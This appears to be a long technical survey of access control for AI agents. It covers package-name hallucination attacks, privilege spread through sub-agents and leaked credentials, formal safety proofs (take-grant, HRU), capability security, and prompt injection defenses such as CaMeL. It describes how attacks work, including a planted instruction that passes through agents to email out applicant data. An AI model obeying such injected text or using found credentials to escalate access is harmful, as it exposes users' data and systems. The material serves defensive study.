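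Some packages run code during installation. The rest of their code runs when a program loads the package, typically with all of that program's access. The user has approved only the package's name, and probably nobody involved has read its code. The same name may also install different code later, because the publisher may release a new version. Developers can prevent unexpected changes by fixing the version numbers, but they can do this without knowing what those versions contain.

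Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, the main one for JavaScript, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads before publishing them (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

A safety argument needs to distinguish code that the agent calls from code that runs by itself. A new charting function only adds to what the agent can call. Code that runs during installation can open files or contact a server without another tool call from the model. The harness checks the install command but does not detect these later steps, so only the sandbox and the limits of the user's account can stop them. Even a sandbox that blocks the rest of the internet may leave a package mirror reachable, and one such mirror was involved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026.

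### Invented package names

Human developers took the same risks with packages long before agents existed. With agents, a language model may also choose which package to install, and models sometimes generate names of packages that do not exist. If someone has published malicious code under that name, the installation succeeds and the code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

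Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement. They gave 16 models, three commercial ones from OpenAI and 13 open ones, two sets of programming tasks. One set came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the other from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To find out which packages each sample needed, they looked for install commands and asked the model that wrote the sample, once showing it the code and once the original task. They then compared the package names with January 2024 lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

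Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7 percent) referred to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and the open ones invented 21.7 percent. The researchers also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 percent of the prompts and never came back for 39 percent. A recurring name is more useful to an attacker, who can register it once and wait for a model to suggest it again.

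Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same tasks and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Together the models wrote 199,840 answers. Churilov checked the package names against the live registries in November and counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
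|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, tested in April 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package mentions | 5.2% (commercial average), 21.7% (open average) | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Lowest rate for one model | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, did about as well as the commercial models. The lowest rate of invented package names had not fallen in two years. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach several companies' customers. The tasks had been public since January 2025, so the true rates may be higher if the newer models trained on them.

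An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. Of 2,282 names that the models had invented, 25 (about 1 percent) were on a registry six months later, so an agent that tries to install an invented package will usually get an error. At least one of the 25 had carried malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names online during those six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. The published names were registered no more often than the others, although the test could have detected only a large effect.

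An agent could avoid only some of these mistakes by checking that a package exists before installing it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's rates exclude such names if the package existed before the model suggested it, so they understate how often a model picks the wrong package.

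Both large studies measured code that models wrote, not packages that agents installed. Churilov notes that an agent able to look things up might not invent names at all. But an agent with a shell may install a package within seconds, before a developer has a chance to read the code and notice an odd name. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the attacker's code may then run in the agent's own environment and from there send out data or attack connected systems. An early experiment suggests that people often miss odd names too. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those may have come from automated scanners.

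### Sub-agents and credentials

Some agents can start other agents. An agent with no email tool can still get an email sent if it can give instructions to a sub-agent that has one. A review of the first agent's tools would list "start a sub-agent" as one action, but what that action can do depends on the sub-agent's tools. Sub-agents can also get around a limit on the number of actions, unless their actions count toward the first agent's limit. If the limit is ten actions per agent, ten sub-agents could take a hundred.

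A sub-agent's reach also depends on what the first agent passes to it. Alexander describes an agent that sends out several sub-agents to research products. It creates one shopping basket and gives each of them the basket's identifier, so that they all add to the same order, while each opens its own browser. The identifier is ordinary text and will end up in chat logs and prompts, so Alexander advises that servers check on every call whether the caller may use the basket. A server without logins can't check this, so anyone who has the identifier can use the basket until it expires.

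Credentials can also expand the set of actions an agent can take. Suppose a coding agent with a shell and a project folder opens a settings file to find out why a program crashes, and the file contains the password to the customer database. The agent could already send requests to the database, but they would have been rejected. With the password, they would succeed. The agent gained this access by reading a file it was allowed to read, without any new tool or rule change.

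This was possible only because the password was in a readable file, the agent's computer could reach the database over the network, and the database accepted the password from any caller. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented it. None of them appears in the list of tools, so a reviewer has to inspect the computer and the network as well.

A tool server usually has its own credential, which expands what the agent can do. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, advises that a server's token should give access only to what its tools need. If an issue tracker's server holds an administrator's token, a bug in one of its tools may let the agent do things that only an administrator should.

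The access a credential gives can also widen during use. Since November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) has supported "incremental scope consent", which lets an agent start with narrow access and ask the user to approve more when a task needs it. This is better than asking for all access at the start, but a server may offer different tools to users with different access, so one approval can also lengthen the tool list. The July 2026 revision added a limit on credentials by requiring that a harness not reuse those from one authorization server with another.

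### Describing a configuration with NIST's taxonomies

A tool list therefore doesn't describe an agent fully enough for a safety review. NIST's August 2025 workshop report has two taxonomies that together cover more. The first sorts tools by function. Perception tools bring information in, reasoning tools help the model plan, calculate or remember, and action tools directly affect the environment. NIST divides action tools into authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction and agent interaction. These categories include logging in and starting a sub-agent, which a reviewer might not think of as tools.

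The second taxonomy sorts tools by access and by whether the environment is trusted. Its access levels are read-only, constrained write and full write. A coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access, while an agent that operates a web browser has constrained write access in an untrusted environment. NIST describes code execution as "plausibly unlimited" unless the developer constrains it.

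For a coding agent with five tools, a reviewer might fill in the two taxonomies like this:

| Tool | Function | Access | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Perception (sensor) | Read only | Untrusted |
| Shell | Action (running code) | Write | Trusted, if the agent installs no public packages |
| Public issue tracker, through MCP | Action (software extension) | Constrained write | Untrusted, because strangers can post issues |
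| Cloud login | Action (authentication) | Depends on the account | Trusted |
| Sub-agent | Action (agent interaction) | Depends on its tools | Depends on its tools |

The workshop's participants also suggested recording whether an action is reversible and how well people can monitor it, and some favored combining several taxonomies. None of these measures accounts for later changes by itself. If the agent installs a package from a public registry, the shell's environment is no longer fully trusted. If the issue tracker's operator adds a tool that deletes projects, the label "constrained write" may no longer be accurate. The reviewer would need to date the table, note the package versions and tool descriptions it is based on, and check it again when any of them changes.

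## When it can be proved that access will not spread

A reviewer who can't keep the list of an agent's actions up to date may still be able to list the rules by which its access changes. If those rules are fixed, the reviewer can ask whether any sequence of changes would give the agent a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked this about shared computers in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system, but that algorithms exist for some restricted kinds.

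### The access matrix

Their model represents a system at one moment as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, something that can act, such as a running program. Each column stands for an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one program can have rights over another. Each cell contains the rights the row's subject has over the column's object.

In one of the paper's examples, two programs named Sam and Joe start with no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe execute the first and read the second. The matrix now looks like this:

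| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command can first test whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they all do, it carries out a list of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they can't test whether a right is absent. Sam gave Joe access to Data with this command:

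```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

This model makes a weaker assumption than a fixed action space. Sam can do more after creating a file than before, and the model only requires the rules for such changes to stay the same.

### The safety question

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks that right.

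By this definition, Sam leaked a right by sharing a file, so leaks are not always bad. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. Before Sam lets Joe read Data, Sam would want to know whether Joe could then pass that access on without his help. Under the example's rules Joe could not, because only a file's owner can grant rights to it and no command grants ownership of an existing file.

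### Why no algorithm works for every system

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, so no such algorithm exists.

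They use one subject for each tape cell that the head has visited, and turn the machine's symbols and states into rights. Each subject's right to itself is the symbol in its cell, and the subject under the head also holds the current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and the last one holds a right called "end". If the tape reads W X Y Z and the head is on the second cell in state *q*, the matrix is:

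| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
| **s₂** | | X, *q* | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for reading X in state *q* is to write Y, move left and go into state *p*. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ holds *q* and X. It then deletes *q* and X, enters Y for s₂ and enters *p* for s₁. If the head moves right past the last cell, another command creates a new subject, so the tape can grow without limit. At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The final state is represented by a right, which leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

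Even for a single set of commands, there may be no algorithm that can decide, for every starting matrix, whether access will spread. Harrison and colleagues proved this with a set of commands that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that the question is also undecidable when asked about a particular subject, object and right, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

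### Restricted systems

An algorithm does exist if every command consists of a single step. Such a command can't both create a subject and give it rights, which the command that extends the tape has to do. New subjects are therefore indistinguishable, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more than one, and the algorithm has to check only a limited number of sequences of commands.

The original proof also assumed, wrongly, that deletions could be ignored. If the only cell in a matrix already contains a right, entering the right again is not a leak, but deleting it and then entering it is. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake and corrected the proof, so the result still holds. It has little practical use, though, because even Sam's command for creating a file takes two steps, one to create the file and one to record its owner.

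Another restriction is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. The number of possible matrices is then finite, and an algorithm could in principle search them all. But even five subjects, ten objects and three rights give 150 entries, each present or absent, and so 2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time in the worst case. Safety is technically decidable for every real computer because its memory is finite, but the answer may still be impractical to find.

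The question can be decidable even when a system allows creation. According to *Decidability* (2014), a set of lecture slides, an algorithm can answer it for systems that never delete or destroy anything, if each command tests for only one right. Without the limit on tests, the question is undecidable.

### The take-grant model

Lipton and Snyder's take-grant model (1977) allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules. It draws the matrix as a graph, in which an arrow from *x* to *y* carries the rights that *x* has to *y*. Two of these rights, take and grant, control how the others move. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, in which *x* must be a subject:

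- **Take:** if *x* has take over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has to *z*.
- **Grant:** if *x* has grant over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has to *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up any of its rights to *y*.

A linear-time algorithm can decide whether *p* could ever acquire a right to *q*, so doubling the size of the graph roughly doubles the work. If everything in the graph is a subject, *p* can acquire the right exactly when some subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects *p* to that subject. Objects can't apply a rule, so a chain can pass through them only in certain patterns, which the algorithm also checks. It doesn't have to consider what the subjects might create later, because new subjects and objects can't connect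 parts of the graph that were unconnected at the start.

### An agent, a build server and a database

Suppose an agent can read a company's database, and a build server, which compiles and tests the company's software, can write to it. Somebody once saved the build server's access token in one of the database's tables. In the model, the token amounts to a take right over the build server. The graph has three arrows:

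| From | To | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Database | read, take |
| Database | Build server | take |
| Build server | Database | write |

The agent can get write access in two steps:

1. The agent takes the right "take over the build server" from the database, by copying the token.
2. The agent takes the right "write to the database" from the build server, by logging in with the token.

The best arrow to remove is the one from the database to the build server, which means deleting the token from the table and canceling it in case anyone has a copy. The agent can still read the database and the build server can still write to it. But no chain of take or grant arrows now connects the agent to the build server, the only holder of the right to write. Under the four rules, the agent can therefore never get that right, however many sub-agents it creates and whatever the build server does.

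Now suppose an administrator lets the agent send credentials to the build server, which adds a grant arrow from the agent to the build server. It looks as if rights could travel only toward the server, but they can also come back:

1. The agent creates a folder and has take and grant over it.
2. The agent gives the build server grant over the folder.
3. The build server grants the folder its write right, by saving a database credential there.
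4. The agent takes the write right from the folder.

The third step needs the build server's cooperation. Snyder distinguishes this from theft, in which someone acquires a right without any of its original holders granting it to anyone. The agent could steal write access by itself with the token in the table, but with only the grant arrow, the build server has to share it. A reviewer who trusts the build server might accept that risk, but that trust is probably misplaced if the server runs scripts written by the agent.

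### Applying the proofs to agents

Starting a sub-agent is much like creating a subject in the take-grant model. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) defines starting a sub-agent as adding an agent to a network, with a link from its parent and its own set of capabilities. A new take-grant subject has no rights until another subject passes it some, but the paper found that agent frameworks can give a sub-agent access to more resources than its task requires. A take-grant proof still holds if the sub-agent starts with no more than its parent's rights, but it no longer applies if the sub-agent starts with rights its parent could not have granted, because the framework is then using a different rule for creation. The same test works for an installed package whose code runs by itself.

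Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case, but plenty of cases can still be settled. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a certain sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, but it doesn't follow that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible," as the survey claims. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their own result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just need to consider restricted or individual cases.

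In one of Tripunitara and Li's examples, subjects can create other subjects and files without limit, and can transfer ownership. The only command that grants the right to read a file requires the giver to have that right already. No subject has it at the start, so no subject can ever get it.

Proofs also exist for a real operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, described the access rules of seL4, a small kernel for secure devices, as a take-grant model. Their machine-checked proofs establish that the model is decidable and show how to confine parts of a system. The theorem in *seL4 enforces integrity* covers systems that create and delete objects and delegate authority as they run.

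In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every agent, whether it is safe. They call a program dangerous if it behaves the same way as a known dangerous program, however differently it is written. Suppose an agent runs a harmless tool and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether the agent is safe then requires predicting whether the tool will finish, which no algorithm can do for every tool and input. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter the dangerous program as data.

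The question becomes decidable if context, stored values and running time are limited and a computer can check the list of dangerous programs, but answering it can still be impractical. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine every context the agent could reach. If the context holds just ten digits, that can mean slightly more than ten billion contexts (10¹⁰ + 9).

These theorems are about what an agent will run, whereas the take-grant model is used to work out what access it could ever acquire. Access is often easier to settle, because a proof about it covers every choice the agent might make, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Once the company cancels the token, the agent may still run a program that tries to overwrite the database, but the program will lack the right to do so. Franco and Gershenson's title is therefore too sweeping if "safety"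 includes keeping an agent away from a particular database. Their theorems do rule out a perfect filter that recognizes every dangerous program by its behavior.

### Flaws, information and influence

An access proof applies to the real system only if the graph it starts from is accurate. A reviewer who didn't know about the token in the table would have drawn no arrow from the database to the build server, and would have proved that the agent could never write to the database. A software flaw has the same effect as a missing arrow. If a bug lets the agent log in to the build server without a token, the agent gains rights it couldn't have gained under the rules. seL4's integrity proof extends to the kernel's C code, which rules out many such flaws in the kernel but not in the programs that run on it.

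Information can also spread without any access right spreading. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives an example in which Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. A proof that Baker can't acquire the right to read the original would be correct, but Baker would still learn its contents. Similarly, a build server could leak a company's secret key by printing it in a log that the agent can read.

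Bishop and Snyder add four rules for such transfers and give a linear-time test for whether information can pass from one place to another by those rules. The test needs a graph that includes every place where one party can write and another can read. For an agent, these places might include logs, issue trackers and web addresses as well as files.

Their rules track who can read what, but not the agent's influence over what others write. If the build server runs a script from the agent that empties a table, the agent has changed the database without having write access to it. In capability-based security terms, the agent has the authority to change the database but not the permission.

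## Capability-based security

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. A program without a capability to a file has no way even to request that file. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers with many users. In the 1966 design, every computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read or execute it.

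Most computers use access lists instead. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks whether the account it is running under is on the list. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, because the program uses a right without selecting it. An agent's shell tool usually has ambient authority. If the model requests `cat salaries.csv`, the command works whenever the user's account may open the file, even if the task has nothing to do with salaries.

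Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In `cp a.txt b.txt`, the shell passes `cp` two file names. `cp` then opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's access.

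On an ordinary computer, a newly installed charting package starts with access to everything the user's account can reach. In a pure capability system, it would start with access only to what the agent passed to it, perhaps the sales figures and one image file to write to.

### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told in 1988. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

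1. The company kept its compiler, which translates programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. It gave the compiler the right to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics in one of them.
2. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the debugging file.
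4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw that the compiler could write to files in SYSX and opened BILL. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for someone else. It had some rights of its own and some from the user, and no way to specify which to use.

Checking the caller's identity did not help, because the caller was the compiler, which was allowed to write to BILL. Checking the user's identity instead would have protected BILL but also blocked writes to the statistics file, which users should not be able to change. Having the compiler check the file name was not sensible either. Some users might have good reason to write to SYSX, and a list of forbidden names would need an update whenever the company added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a new system call that let the compiler choose between its own rights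 and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and others involved things besides files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. The user passes it another capability for the debugging output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and typing its name doesn't grant one. The compiler doesn't have to check the user's permissions, because the capability both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it.

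This still requires a well-written compiler. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can remain confused if it tries every key it holds until one works, so the compiler has to keep track of what each key is for.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted text borrows the user's authority. Capabilities alone help less here than they did with the compiler. A malicious web page can't pass the agent any capabilities, but the agent already holds the user's. The compiler could keep its two capabilities in separate variables and use each for one purpose, but a language model reads the user's request and the web page in the same prompt, and nobody can guarantee that it will keep them apart.

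### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro adapted from Bishop and Snyder the distinction between permission, which is direct, and authority, which includes effects through other programs. In these terms, Baker, who read a copy of Charlie's file in a shared mailbox, had authority but not permission to read the file. The library agent had permission to edit only the calendar, but it also had authority to unlock the door, because calendar events unlocked it.

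Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. A reviewer who checks only permissions would approve the library agent.

Authority is harder to work out, because it depends on how other programs behave. A reviewer who knows only which programs are connected can answer "no" or "maybe" when asked whether the agent could open the door. Knowing how the door system works can turn a "maybe" into a "no", for example if the system ignores events that the agent created. Miller and Shapiro complain that thirty years of formal security research effectively treated every program as hostile, and so overlooked programs whose purpose is to limit access. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

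### Attenuation and revocation

Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of a capability. Suppose an agent holds a capability to a user's mailbox and wants a sub-agent to answer one customer. The agent can create a small program that holds the mailbox capability and offers only one operation, "reply in this thread", and give the sub-agent a capability to that program. The program could also stop after three replies, a limit that an ordinary access list cannot express. According to Surapani and colleagues, every step of delegation in a well-designed system narrows the access.

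Taking access back also requires an intermediary, because nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it. In the method that Miller and colleagues describe, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol for a limited time:

1. Alice creates two linked objects, F and R. F sends every message it receives through R to Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a capability to F and keeps R for herself.
3. Bob uses F as if it were Carol.
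4. When Alice wants to end the access, she tells R to stop forwarding.

Bob still has his capability to F, but it no longer works, and neither does any copy he gave to Ted. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* described this method in 1974. Revocation can't undo earlier actions, so an agent that copied a customer list before losing access still has the copy.

### Objections to capabilities

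*Capability Myths Demolished* responds to three objections, one of which is that capabilities and access lists are the same thing. In an access matrix, an access list is a column and a program's capabilities are a row, so both seem to record the same facts. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix shows access at a single moment, and that the two systems differ in how that access can change. An access list has to name the parties it lets in, so in practice it names user accounts, which change slowly. A capability system can give every running copy of a program its own rights, so two agents working for one user could have different access, even if both had just started.

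Another objection is that capabilities can't stop access from spreading, since anyone who holds one can pass it on. Boebert gave a well-known argument for this in 1984. In it, Alice has low security clearance, and Bob has high clearance and can read secrets. Bob may read low-level memory but must not write to it, because he could leak secrets that way. Alice has a capability to write to low-level memory, and she stores it there. Bob reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into low-level memory.

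Miller and colleagues answer that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data, which nearly all capability systems prevent. Those systems control the passing of capabilities separately from data, so Bob could read the low-level data without obtaining Alice's capability. A program also needs a capability to another program before it can send that program anything. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can therefore never gain one, much as in the take-grant proofs.

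Boebert's objection does apply to most agents, though. Miller and colleagues accept that it holds for capabilities that people can copy and hand out like keys. Most agents' credentials are of that kind, including the access token in the earlier take-grant example, which was an ordinary string of characters. A harness can reduce the problem by withholding the token and giving the model only a label, such as "connection 3", that is useless outside the session.

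*Capability Myths Demolished* answers the last objection, that nobody can revoke a capability, with the pair of forwarding objects. In an email quoted in a mailing-list reply of the same title (Frantz 2015), Jerry Leichter complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by meeting objections with extensions to the capability model. This criticism seems unfair to the forwarding objects, which Miller and Shapiro built using only what the 1966 design provided. It is fairer as a criticism of the reply to Boebert, which depends on a separation between capabilities and data that some systems lack.

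### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal, which uses one language model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and email the summary to Julie. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

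```
notes = read_file("meeting_notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email("julie@example.com", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a competitor, the quarantined model may write a strange summary, but it can't add a second email to the program, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the notes.

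The plan alone doesn't protect the data that flows through it. If the user had asked the agent to email whoever chaired the meeting, the address would come from the notes, and an attacker who could edit the notes could change it. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls its "Sources" and "Readers". Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

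CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are not capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. A capability to a file lets its holder use the file, whereas a CaMeL tag restricts what the interpreter may do with a value.

### Attack rates and lost tasks

The standard test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker, set in an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that CaMeL was much more secure on it than three other defenses and cost comparatively little in completed tasks. They then adapted the test for systems in which one agent delegates to several others, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

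| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model.

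All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents worked the same way. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent's planning model never received that instruction, but its program inserted the summary into a message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and added the email to its plan. The attack succeeded even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, so securing each agent separately was not enough to protect the system.

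Multi-CaMeL, their extension, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program included that possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that some tasks are impossible under this design because the necessary steps are themselves in untrusted data. "Do what Priya's email asks" is an example.

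The tags also miss some leaks. Suppose a program sets `found` to false and changes it to true only if the notes mention layoffs. If they don't, the second assignment never runs, so `found` stays untagged even though its value depends on the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags don't protect every plan if they follow data but not the choice of branch. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close the gap.

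### Agents that write capability-safe code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capabilities in the original sense. The paper's agent acts by writing programs in a restricted version of Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code uses. To read files, the agent requests a capability that covers one folder and works only inside a marked block of code. The compiler rejects any program that tries to keep the capability after the block ends.

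Secret files arrive in a wrapper that the agent can't open. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities, so the function can count the words in a contract but can't send them anywhere. A separate trusted model can summarize the contract, and the summary stays wrapped. The user can read the text on screen, but the agent's own model receives only asterisks.

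Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, including prompt injections and direct requests for secrets. No secrets leaked when they were wrapped. Without the wrapper, secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6 percent with MiniMax M2.5. Writing Scala instead of using ordinary tools had little effect on the agents' performance. MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7 percent of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with Scala and 43.3 percent with ordinary tools, while all three models in a customer service test did slightly better with Scala.

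The compiler can check only the agent's Scala code. Once the agent starts an external program, the protection depends on the list of commands it may run, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for critical uses. A coding agent that mostly runs shell commands and installs packages does much of its work outside the compiler's checks.

### Who decides what to hand over

Hardy's compiler needed two capabilities, and its programmers knew what each was for. In the `cat` example, the user chose the files by typing their names. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) conclude from such cases that nobody can tell how much access a program needs until someone makes a request, so the request should also grant that access. For example, a word processor could receive access to a document when the user picks it from a list. They argue against sandboxes with fixed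 rules because a program's needs change as it runs.

Users often don't pick the resources an agent will need. "Find out why last month's sales chart is wrong and fix it" doesn't name a file, and the agent may have to read several before it discovers that the error is in a database. Christodorescu and colleagues raised this problem with the GitLab comment. No developer has chosen the agent's permissions in advance, as one would for a phone app, so someone or something has to predict the right access from a request in ordinary language. In CaMeL, the planning model makes this prediction, which it does well only when it can foresee the steps.

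*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes deriving narrow rights from each task. A language model writes a short-lived "lease" listing what the agent may do, and ordinary software validates the lease before anything takes effect. Each source of text can fill in only certain parts of a lease, so text in a document can't determine where data goes, and no lease can exceed the user's own access. These restrictions limit the damage from a bad lease, but they can't guarantee that the lease matches what the user meant. If the user asks the agent to "tidy up this folder", a lease that allows deletion and one that doesn't could both be valid. For the sales chart, a lease that is too narrow would block the agent from the database, and one that is too broad would restore much of the ambient authority that capabilities were supposed to remove.

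The agent could instead start with little access and request more as it works. By then it has usually read untrusted text, which may have prompted the request. If the user decides each time, the result may be what Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro call "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". If another language model decides, an attacker can try to fool that model too. Christodorescu and colleagues note that even a guard that correctly denies access 99 percent of the time leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit.

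An agent can be tricked into misusing a capability it properly holds. For example, someone might send an agent that can pay invoices a genuine-looking invoice with a different account number. *AgentCap* (2026), which checks capabilities at a gateway outside the model, acknowledges that narrow capabilities are not enough when an attacker controls the details of a legitimate operation. It therefore also sets rules about where data came from and revokes an agent's capabilities after too many suspicious requests, though a single well-forged invoice might not look suspicious.

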